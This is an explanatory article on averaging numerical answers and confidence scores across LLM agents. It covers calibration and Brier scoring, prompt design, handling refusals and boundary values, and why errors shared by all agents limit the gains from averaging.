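# Averaging Numerical Answers and Confidence Scores Across LLM Agents

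## What is averaged and how the result is scored

Averaging across agents means asking each agent the same question, collecting one number from each, and taking the mean as the group's answer. An agent here is either a distinct language model or one of several separate calls to the same model. Separate calls can return different numbers because a model normally draws its output at random from likely continuations.

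If some agents answer too high and others too low, part of the error cancels in the mean. Shared error, which all the agents have in common, remains no matter how many agents answer. Nobody can tell from the average alone how much of each kind of error remains, so it needs to be checked against questions with known answers.

### Three kinds of number

The simplest case is an estimate of a quantity. Suppose three agents estimate the length of the Danube at 2,600, 2,850 and 2,950 km. The group's answer is the mean, 2,800 km. The river is about 2,850 km long, so the group's error is 50 km.

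A truth probability is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a stated claim is to be true. For the claim that the Danube flows through ten countries, the agents might give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.8. The mean is also a truth probability for that claim, because all three estimates are for the same claim.

A confidence score is the probability an agent gives that its own answer is correct, so the scores being averaged may refer to different answers. Suppose three agents are asked which river is the longest in Europe. Two answer the Volga, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and the third answers the Danube, with 0.9. The mean of the three scores is 0.8, but it mixes confidence in the Volga with confidence in the Danube. Averaging only the two Volga scores gives 0.75 but leaves out the third agent. If each score is instead converted to a probability that the Volga is the longest, the third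 agent's is at most 0.1, and the mean is at most 0.53. Because the same replies can produce such different group scores, a report of averaged confidence has to state which calculation it used. *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), an early example, has agents vote on the answer and takes their mean confidence as the group's score.

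The group's combined number for a claim is its truthfulness estimate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems whose agents discuss a question before settling it, describes averaged scores as a more reliable assessment of truthfulness. The average estimates whether a claim is true, which can be confused with the models' honesty. A model is honest when its output matches its own internal estimate. Three agents trained on text that repeats a popular myth can all give the myth 0.9 without misreporting, and an agent that does misreport can happen to pull the average closer to the truth. All the measures defined below compare numbers with facts, so a good result on them does not establish that any model is honest.

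### Why words and categories need a vote

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) sets out what each way of combining answers requires. A plurality vote picks the most frequent answer and works for any set of options. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, so it needs options that have an order, such as letter grades or phrases like "unlikely" and "likely". The mean needs numbers, so it cannot combine names, diagnoses or letter grades.

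Averaging also needs a scale that is not arbitrary. Temperature meets this requirement. Readings of 10 °C and 20 °C average to 15 °C, and the same readings in Fahrenheit, 50 and 68, average to 59, which is 15 °C. Dietrich and List give earthquake severity as an example that fails. On a magnitude scale where each step means ten times the ground motion, estimates of 5 and 7 average to 6, but averaging the ground motions and converting back gives about 6.7. Probabilities have the same problem, because averaging them directly gives a different result from averaging their log-odds and converting back.

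Averaging linked quantities separately can also make them inconsistent. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts each estimate a country's number of workers, output per worker and total output. Each expert's total equals the product of their other two estimates, but this does not hold for the averages. The average estimates of 30 million workers and €103,000 per worker imply a total output of €3,090 billion, while the average estimate of total output is about €3,016 billion. A group that needs consistent figures can average the inputs and calculate the total from them.

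### Origins

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. In *Nature* the following year, he reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and corrected the median to 1,208 lb and the true weight to 1,197 lb. (Dietrich and List still quote the published figures.) The mean guess, which Galton gave only after a correspondent raised the matter, equalled the corrected true weight. Galton preferred the median because a majority would reject any other value as too high or too low. The exact match was partly luck, and the competition involved only one ox.

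For probabilities, the usual reference is the opinion pool that Stone proposed in 1961. Stone considered a group whose members agree on how good each outcome would be and disagree on how likely the outcomes are. The group acts on a weighted sum of its members' probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The linear pool is a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. With equal weights it is the plain mean. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) notes that writers generally attribute the idea to Laplace. One attraction it lists is that when all members hold the same opinion, the pool returns that opinion. A standard objection is that pooling first and then updating on new evidence can give a different answer from updating each member and then pooling.

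Forecasters took up averaging in earnest after a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the half-century that followed and concluded that equal-weight averages are hard to beat, even with weighting schemes that should do better in theory.

Early systems of language-model agents voted on categories and averaged scores. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used agents to judge text written by other models. By default, two agents with different assigned roles discussed each text over two rounds. The system then took a majority vote when the task was to choose the better of two replies, and the mean when it was to give a score. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes the same two methods, along with later systems that weight each agent's vote by its confidence. Chan and colleagues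 tested the averaged scores on replies by six systems to 60 dialogues. The rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over four qualities such as naturalness and coherence, was 0.684 for two GPT-4 agents and 0.658 for one. With ChatGPT, a weaker model, it was 0.552 for two agents and 0.544 for one. These gains are small, and they can't be attributed to averaging alone because the agents discussed each text first.

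Voting and averaging can also give different results from the same scores, because a vote doesn't reflect how far each score is from the cutoff between yes and no. In *DialogGuard* (2025), a system that rates the psychosocial safety of chatbot replies, several calls each return a score between 0 and 1. The system uses a threshold to convert each score to a yes or no for a majority vote, and it also reports the mean score. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.05 produce a "yes" by two votes to one, but their mean is 0.36, which is below the threshold.

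Averaging is uncommon in debate systems. A survey by Motger and colleagues found 97 approaches that define how to combine the agents' positions into one output. Of these, 46.4% used a majority vote and 4.1%, or about four, used an average. The survey excludes systems whose agents never communicate with each other, including most work on forecasting, where averages are routine.

### Calibration, Brier score, ECE and AUROC

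An estimate of a quantity can be scored by its distance from the true value. A probability is harder to judge from one case, because claims that deserve a probability of 0.8 are still false one time in five. Probabilities are therefore scored over a set of claims with known answers. The table gives invented examples of the probabilities three agents might assign to ten claims, five of which are true.

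| Claim | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Mean | Outcome | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | true | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | true | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 | true | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | true | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | false | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | true | 0.49 |
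| 7 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | false | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | false | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | false | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | false | 0.09 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Write Y = 1 for a true claim and Y = 0 for a false one. In the definition that Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use, probabilities are calibrated if, for every value p that occurs,

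Pr(Y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p

Of the five claims that the group put at 0.8, four are true, which is an exact match. Of the five at 0.3, one is true, a frequency of 0.2, so the group was slightly underconfident there: 0.3 is not extreme enough. (Averaging can itself produce underconfidence, even from calibrated agents.)

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses such comparisons into one number. It sorts the N predictions into bins of similar probability and averages the gaps:

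ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | mean probability in bin b − share of true claims in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. For the table, ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.3 − 0.2| = 0.05. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores language models' forecasts using ten bins of equal width. Lin and colleagues warn that the number and type of bins can change which method scores best. Yang and colleagues describe ECE in terms of squared error, whereas the standard version uses the absolute gap. ECE is also unstable in small samples. With five claims in a bin, one different outcome changes the observed frequency by 0.2.

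Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, writing at the US Weather Bureau, addressed the long-disputed question of how to grade weather forecasts. The score that now carries his name is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − Yᵢ)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means being certain and wrong every time. (Brier's original version adds the squared differences for both outcomes, so its values are twice as large.) The squared errors in the table sum to 1.65, so the group's Brier score is 0.165.

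AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the numbers rank the claims. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(pᵢ > pⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0) + ½ Pr(pᵢ = pⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0)

Five true and five false claims make 25 true-false pairs. The group ranks 16 pairs correctly, ranks one wrongly, and ties on eight. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC = (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. The calculation is the same for confidence scores, with correct and wrong answers in place of true and false claims.

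Half of the claims in the table are true. A program that output this base rate, 0.5, for every claim would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling true claims from false ones. Conversely, halving all the group's means, to 0.4 and 0.15, would ruin their calibration without changing how they rank the claims.

| Probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.05 | 0.165 | 0.80 |
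| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Group mean, halved | 0.225 | 0.241 | 0.80 |

Judged by ECE alone, the useless program wins. Judged by AUROC alone, the halved numbers are as good as the originals. Calibration and the ability to separate true from false therefore have to appear together in any report of results. The Brier score reflects both, as a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 makes explicit:

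Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, 0.005 in the table. Resolution is the average squared distance between the share of true claims in each bin and the base rate, here 0.09. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), here 0.25, where b is the base rate. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165. For the program that always outputs 0.5, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the score is 0.25.

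Peng and colleagues point out that a lower ECE does not necessarily mean a lower Brier score, and Yang and colleagues' results include an example. On SciQ, a set of science questions, their deliberating agents had an ECE of 0.035 and a Brier score of 0.129. A baseline that combined stated confidence with the agreement among six sampled answers had a worse ECE (0.053) but a better Brier score (0.094).

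Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, because the score of a constant forecast at the base rate depends on that rate. If only 10% of claims are true, a constant forecast of 0.1 scores 0.09, so a group that scores 0.12 has done worse than the constant. The Brier skill score corrects for this by giving the improvement over the constant forecast as a fraction of that forecast's score. For the toy group, it is 1 − 0.165/0.25 = 0.34. In tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number.

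## Asking agents for numbers that can be averaged

Two agents that estimate the population of Cairo might answer 10 million and 22 million and both be right, one for the city proper and the other for the metropolitan area. Their mean, 16 million, is the population of neither, so the prompt has to name one quantity, one unit and one date for all agents. If the prompt asks for the probability that a claim is true, it has to give a single claim and define when it counts as true. For example, "The Danube flows through ten countries" is true if countries that the river only borders count, and false otherwise.

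The answer key also has to match the format of the answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open-weight models Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. One of their question sets records only the power of ten of each answer. If the true value is 9,000, the key lists 1,000, and a perfect estimate is scored as almost a power of ten too high.

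### Independent answers in a fixed format

Each agent should answer in its own conversation, before it sees any other agent's number. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams debate for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error its agents had in common hardly changed.

Putting related claims in one prompt also changes the numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) asked for the probability of a claim B and of the combined claim "B and A", which can't be more probable than B alone. In four model set-ups, the combined claim's probability relative to B's was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher in separate calls than in one. If several claims share a prompt, every agent should get the same set.

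A fixed format lets a program read the replies. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions and asked for replies in JSON, a standard text format for labelled data, with one field for the answer and one for a probability from 0 to 100.

An agent can give its answer and its confidence score in one reply or in two. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a reason to use two. They studied small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and compared the internal activity that goes with high stated confidence to the activity that goes with correct answers. In one Qwen model, the two patterns were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence (a cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 is full alignment), but pointed in opposing directions (−0.63) when it solved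 the problem and rated itself in the same reply. However, in the rating-only condition the models had not yet produced an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a more practical arrangement, in which the model answers first and a separate call asks for a score and explains what 0, 70 and 100 mean.

### Refusals, unreadable replies, and values of 0 and 1

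Some replies seem to contain no usable number, often because the program that extracts it looked in the wrong place. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely statements about everyday scenes were, before and after a new piece of evidence. An early version of the extraction program would have failed on 23% of first replies from Qwen3-8B and 42% of those from OLMo-2-7B, two small open models. The final version, which takes the last answer in each reply, failed on none of the Qwen replies and about 1% of the OLMo replies. When it fails, Jhang sends the same prompt once more, and records the value as missing if the program can't read the second reply either.

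Leaving out missing values can make a model that refuses the hardest questions look better than it is, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal or unreadable reply with a random answer at 25% confidence, the chance that a blind guess among four options is right. By contrast, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, excluded 86 of their 1,000 questions because Gemini 2.5 Flash returned nothing for them.

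For a truth probability, the equivalent of a blind guess is 0.5, or the base rate if it is known. Suppose two agents give 0.8 and 0.7 and a third refuses. The mean is 0.75 without the third agent and 0.67 if the refusal counts as 0.5. *Hearsay or Fact?* adds a check that fills the gap with the least favourable value. Here the extremes of 0 and 1 give means of 0.50 and 0.83. If a decision would be the same at both means, the refusal doesn't affect it.

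A plain mean can include probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, but their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are infinite, so the usual remedy is to move them slightly inward before converting. In the study of multi-estimate elicitation, Jhang limits probabilities to between 0.005 and 0.995 for log-odds calculations and scores errors on the original values.

The limit can matter a great deal. If three agents answer 0.6, 0.6 and 1, their log-odds mean is 0.88 with an upper limit of 0.995 and 0.97 with a limit of 0.9999, while the plain mean is 0.73. Anyone who picks the limit after seeing the answers can move the result, so the limit belongs in the plan, along with the rule for missing values.

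### How stated confidence behaves

According to Jhang's summary, Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

Newer models still give mostly round confidence scores. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent scores made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and 89% to 97% of all scores were multiples of five. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Between 71% and 83% of scores were still multiples of five when the scale was changed to 0–73.

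Confidence scores were slightly more informative on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale for every model Dai and Wang tested. They measured how well the scores separate right from wrong answers, relative to how well the model does the task itself, with 1 meaning that no information is lost. GPT-5.2 reached 0.95 on the 0–20 scale, against 0.92 on 0–100, and LLaMA-4-Maverick reached 0.89 against 0.82.

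Averaging is less useful when an agent's confidence scores crowd into a narrow range. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol put nearly all its answers in the 90–100 range. In one test condition, 123 answers in that range had a mean confidence of 98.5, but 83% of them were right. Averaging several such scores gives another score in the same range. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely, so their averages can vary more from one answer to another.

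Overconfidence can be much worse on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its mean stated probability was 0.617, but the observed success rate was 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant forecast of 0.103 would have scored about 0.09. Selection probably explains part of the overconfidence, because choosing the problems with the highest self-estimates also selects the largest overestimates. Calibration also varies widely between models on the same task. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.12 or 0.13 on a set of proof exercises, while the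 worst models were usually off by 70 to 90 points.

Reasoning has mixed effects on calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration improves as a model reasons, and that non-reasoning models also improve when the prompt contains three examples of slow, step-by-step thinking. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so the gain stopped at standard. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence rose from 6 to 21 points as its reasoning budget increased from 0 to 384 tokens. However, that test measured the model against the confidence levels that climate experts had assigned to statements, not against its own accuracy. Scores can also stay crowded together when a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026),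 a reasoning model that had to rate a partial solution from 0 to 99 typically chose 98 or 99.

Confidence scores also depend on how the question is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice to answer or pass. The rank correlations between the three results were only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the answer-or-pass task, a right answer gained one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering had a higher expected score than passing only if the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. Yet the models passed in 27% of the cases where they stated a confidence of 90 or more.

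Larger models seem to give steadier scores, at least under mild rewording. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a score from 0 to 1 in two equivalent wordings, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The wording of the evidence also matters. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, starting new evidence with "Someone said that" reduced its effect on the models' probabilities by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of 15 model set-ups.

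### Normalizing confidence against alternatives

One way to reduce overconfidence is to also ask the model how confident it is in competing answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call their version Distractor-Normalized Coherence, or DINCO. They argue that a model that knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. It might give 0.6 to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, in a separate call, 0.6 to the claim that the actor was born in 1990. Only one of these claims can be true, so the scores should add up to at most 1, and a total of 1.2 is a sign of overconfidence.

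The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It generates several alternative answers, called distractors.
3. In a separate call for each, it rates its confidence in the original answer and in every distractor.
4. A small second model checks which answers mean the same thing and which contradict each other. Duplicates, and distractors that are compatible with the original answer, get less weight.
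5. The original confidence is divided by the weighted total, unless that total is below 1.

As a formula, with f for the stated confidence, c₀ for the original answer, and u and v for the weights for uniqueness and contradiction:

normalized confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) · u(c) · v(c))

Suppose 1980, 1990 and a third year each get a confidence of 0.6 and full weight. Dividing by the total of 1.8 lowers the confidence in 1980 from 0.6 to 0.33. DINCO then averages this number with the share of freshly sampled answers that agree with the original answer. If two of five samples say 1980, the final score is (0.33 + 0.40)/2, or about 0.37.

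Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DINCO with five distractors and five samples on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. In their main tests, they took confidence from the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. In the text-only version, the model writes its confidence as a percentage instead.

| Method | Test | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
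|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.817 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.785 |
| DINCO | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.097 | 0.155 | 0.879 |
| Model's own confidence | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.089 | 0.183 | 0.786 |
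| DINCO, text only | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.605 |

DINCO improved all three measures when it had access to the model's internal probabilities. With text alone, which is all that some commercial models return, it improved calibration but ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably than agreement among samples did. DINCO took 32% more computation than agreement among ten samples, but on Qwen3-8B even agreement among 100 samples did not match DINCO. These tests cover one model at a time. A group could normalize each agent's score before averaging, but this would take about ten times as many calls.

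### Where different answers come from

The simplest way to get answers with different errors is to call the same model again. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) compares this to the "crowd within", the finding that averaging one person's repeated guesses can improve accuracy. But repeated calls may differ very little. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), the standard deviation of a model's repeated ratings for the same question averaged between 0.02 and 0.13, depending on the model and the questions. Another option is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is.

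| Source of variety | Extra cost | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls to one model | One call per answer | Errors of two answers correlate at 0.91 (Fortuna and Bertalanič) |
| Higher temperature | None | Changes a team's error by about 1% at most (Fortuna and Bertalanič); 88% of GPT-5.2's scores are still multiples of five (Dai and Wang) |
| Reworded prompts | One call per answer, plus checking that the wordings mean the same | Scores of small models can change almost completely with the format (Ghosh and colleagues); those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet change little with the wording (*Look It Up*) |
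| Personas | One call per answer, plus writing the roles | A "calibrated forecaster" role barely changes how well GPT-5.2's scores separate right from wrong (Dai and Wang) |
| Different models | Separate access and prices, and possibly weaker members | Errors correlate at 0.59 (Fortuna and Bertalanič) |

Switching to a different model changes the errors far more than calling the same model again, and mixing models of similar accuracy can bring measurable gains. Fortuna and Bertalanič also gave each agent its own instructions for approaching the problem. This lowered the team's error, but the result was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of prompts they tried. They measured the correlations on Fermi questions using models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest models or to other tasks.

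### Several estimates from one model

Asking for several estimates in one reply is cheaper. Both of Jhang's studies request five probabilities, each with a weight, and take the weighted mean. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted mean is 1.925%, and a separate request for a single number returned 2%.

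The format reduces extreme answers. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, the share of probabilities of at most 5% or at least 95% fell from 29.6% to 4.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 25.2% to 14.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the models responded less to evidence. A new fact moved Qwen3-8B's probability by 18.6 points in the expected direction with a single estimate and by 10.7 with five. GPT-6.1 Sol's shift fell less, from 25.3 points to 22.8.

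Fewer extreme answers don't guarantee more accurate ones. In the study of multi-estimate elicitation, Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one increased the error of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 10.7 points and reduced that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2 points. In a later experiment, on problems whose correct probability can be calculated, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points. Using the weights in the mean instead of ignoring them changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the harm came from asking for weights rather than from averaging with them.

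Five numbers from one reply also aren't equivalent to answers from five agents. The model generates each number with the earlier ones in its context, whereas the human studies of the "crowd within" separated the guesses in time. It is best to reduce the five numbers to one value before averaging across agents.

### A prompt template and a record sheet

The following template asks for a truth probability. The words in capitals stand for details that are the same for every agent.

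> Claim: CLAIM
>
> The claim counts as true if TEST, going by the facts as of DATE.
>
> Estimate the chance that the claim is true, from 0 to 100. Use 0 if it is certainly false, 50 if true and false are equally likely, and 100 if it is certainly true. Decimals are allowed.
>
> Reason first if you need to. End with one line in this form: {"id": "CLAIM-ID", "probability": NUMBER}

For a quantity, the last two instructions call for one number in a stated unit. For a confidence score, the agent answers the question first. In a second call, it is given the question and its answer, and it estimates how likely that answer is to be correct. Dai and Wang's results favour a 0–20 scale for this estimate, with the reply divided by 20.

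The record sheet lists the original number next to the value used, so someone can later apply a different rule. In this invented example, the claim is that the Danube flows through or borders ten countries. The plan allows one retry and limits values to between 0.005 and 0.995 only when computing log-odds.

| Agent | Model and call | Attempts | Number in reply | Status | Value for plain mean | Value for log-odds mean |
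|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model 1, call 1 | 1 | 85 | valid | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | Model 1, call 2 | 1 | 100 | valid, at boundary | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| C | Model 2, call 1 | 2 | 70 | valid after retry | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D | Model 3, call 1 | 2 | none | missing | – | – |

The three valid answers have a plain mean of 0.85 and a log-odds mean of 0.93. A valid answer from agent D would have put the plain mean of all four between 0.64 and 0.89. The sheet also needs the exact prompt, model versions, temperature, date of the calls and, once known, the outcome (here, "true").

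## Averaging estimates of a quantity

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, used five calls to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to estimate how long a line the people of Australia would form if they joined hands. The reference answer is 45.7 million metres.

| Call | Estimate (metres) | Error (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 million | −1.26 |
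| 2 | 2.5 million | −1.26 |
| 3 | 3 million | −1.18 |
| 4 | 25 million | −0.26 |
| 5 | 4 million | −1.06 |
| Geometric mean | 4.5 million | −1.01 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The error is log₁₀(estimate / true value), so −1 means ten times too low and +2 means a hundred times too high. Averaging these errors is the same as taking the geometric mean of the estimates. This is a common way to average Fermi estimates, which can differ by several powers of ten, because the largest one would dominate a plain mean. (Whether a median would be better is a separate choice.)

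All five calls multiplied the population by the length of an arm span, but four of them gave an answer about ten times smaller than the product they had calculated. The average is closer to the truth than four of the five answers, but it is still ten times too low. More calls to the same model would probably make the same mistake.

### What the mean can remove

The error of draw k on question j has three parts:

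e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

The overall bias μ is the model's mean error over all questions. The question-specific part c_j is the model's mean error on question j minus μ, so μ + c_j is the shared error on that question. The residual u_jk is the rest of a call's error, and it changes from call to call. Suppose a model has an overall bias of +0.1, and its calls on the Australian question have a mean error of −1.0. Then c_j is −1.1, and the call with an error of −0.26 has a residual of +0.74.

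Across questions, c_j has mean zero and variance A. On each question, the residuals have mean zero, and B is their variance, averaged over questions.

Suppose also that the draws are conditionally independent: once the question is fixed, one draw's residual carries no information about another's. Separate calls that never see each other's answers should meet this condition. The mean of N draws then has an error of μ + c_j + ū, where ū is the mean of the N residuals. Squaring this and averaging over questions and draws gives

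expected squared error = E[(μ + c_j)²] + 2E[(μ + c_j)ū] + E[ū²] = μ² + A + B/N

The first term equals μ² + A because c_j averages zero. The middle term is zero because the residuals average zero on every question. The last term is B/N because the variance of a mean of N independent values is their average variance divided by N.

Only B/N depends on the number of agents, so adding agents can't reduce the squared error of the mean below μ² + A. An error shared by every answer shifts the median and trimmed mean by the same amount, so they can't remove it either. Getting below this limit requires different agents or outside information, such as questions with known answers.

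Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the formula on ten models. They estimated the shared and residual parts from teams of thirty calls, then predicted the squared error of single agents and smaller teams from separate runs. The predictions were off by 0.6% on average and by 3% at most.

### The effective number of agents

The question-specific share of the variance is

ρ = A / (A + B)

This is also the correlation, across questions, between the errors of two draws. The variance of a team's mean, A + B/N, can be rewritten as (A + B)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Fully independent draws with the same total variance would give (A + B)/N instead. The team is therefore worth this many independent agents:

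effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.9 and N = 30, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.9 = 27.1, so thirty agents are equivalent to 30/27.1, or about 1.1, independent ones. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 1.11 here. The table gives values for a total variance of 1 and no overall bias.

| Agents | Squared error, ρ = 0.9 | Effective number, ρ = 0.9 | Squared error, ρ = 0.6 | Effective number, ρ = 0.6 |
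|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 1.63 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

Averaging the estimates of five agents removes 80% of the residual variance for any ρ, so there is little reason to pay for thirty calls to one model.

Agents can have a high ρ without influencing one another, just as two people who learned the same wrong population figure at school can make the same mistake without meeting. In a November 2026 study of small language models, Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how far each draw fell from the mean for its question and run. These deviations had a correlation between −0.01 and +0.03 for two teammates, which is what independent sampling would produce. The 0.91 correlation between repeated calls to one model appears only across questions, because both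 calls tend to miss the same questions in the same direction.

Anything that makes answers more erratic raises B and lowers ρ, so a low ρ is not an advantage in itself. In one of the November tests, agents from five different models listed the factors of each estimate, and a program multiplied them. The correlation ρ fell from 0.56 to 0.19, but the team's error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude.

### Two studies of Fermi questions

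For the November study, Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions in realFP, a public set. Each team consisted of 2 to 30 calls to the same model, and the calls did not communicate before giving these answers. Most models answered each question about 350 times, enough to separate the shared error from the residuals. The main measure was the mean absolute error in orders of magnitude, with errors above 5 counted as 5.

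A single answer from these models was within a factor of about 3 of the correct value on 12% to 34% of questions, depending on the model, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%.

The median ρ across models was 0.906. Thirty agents had a median error only 1.7% lower than one agent's, and the largest reduction for any model was 5.4%. For Llama 3.3 70B, thirty agents were no better than one.

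To estimate how much averaging could help without shared error, Fortuna and Bertalanič simulated teams from the same answers but randomly made each error positive or negative. This kept the size of the errors but made overestimates and underestimates equally likely on every question. Averaging thirty such answers would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

A ρ of 0.906 allows a reduction of about 9% in squared error. The 1.7% reduction is much smaller, probably in large part because it measures absolute error. If all the answers to a question are on the same side of the truth, the absolute error of their mean equals the mean of their absolute errors, so averaging does not reduce it. For example, the absolute errors of the Australian estimates average 1.01, the same as the team's error, although the team's squared error is 12% below the average for the five calls.

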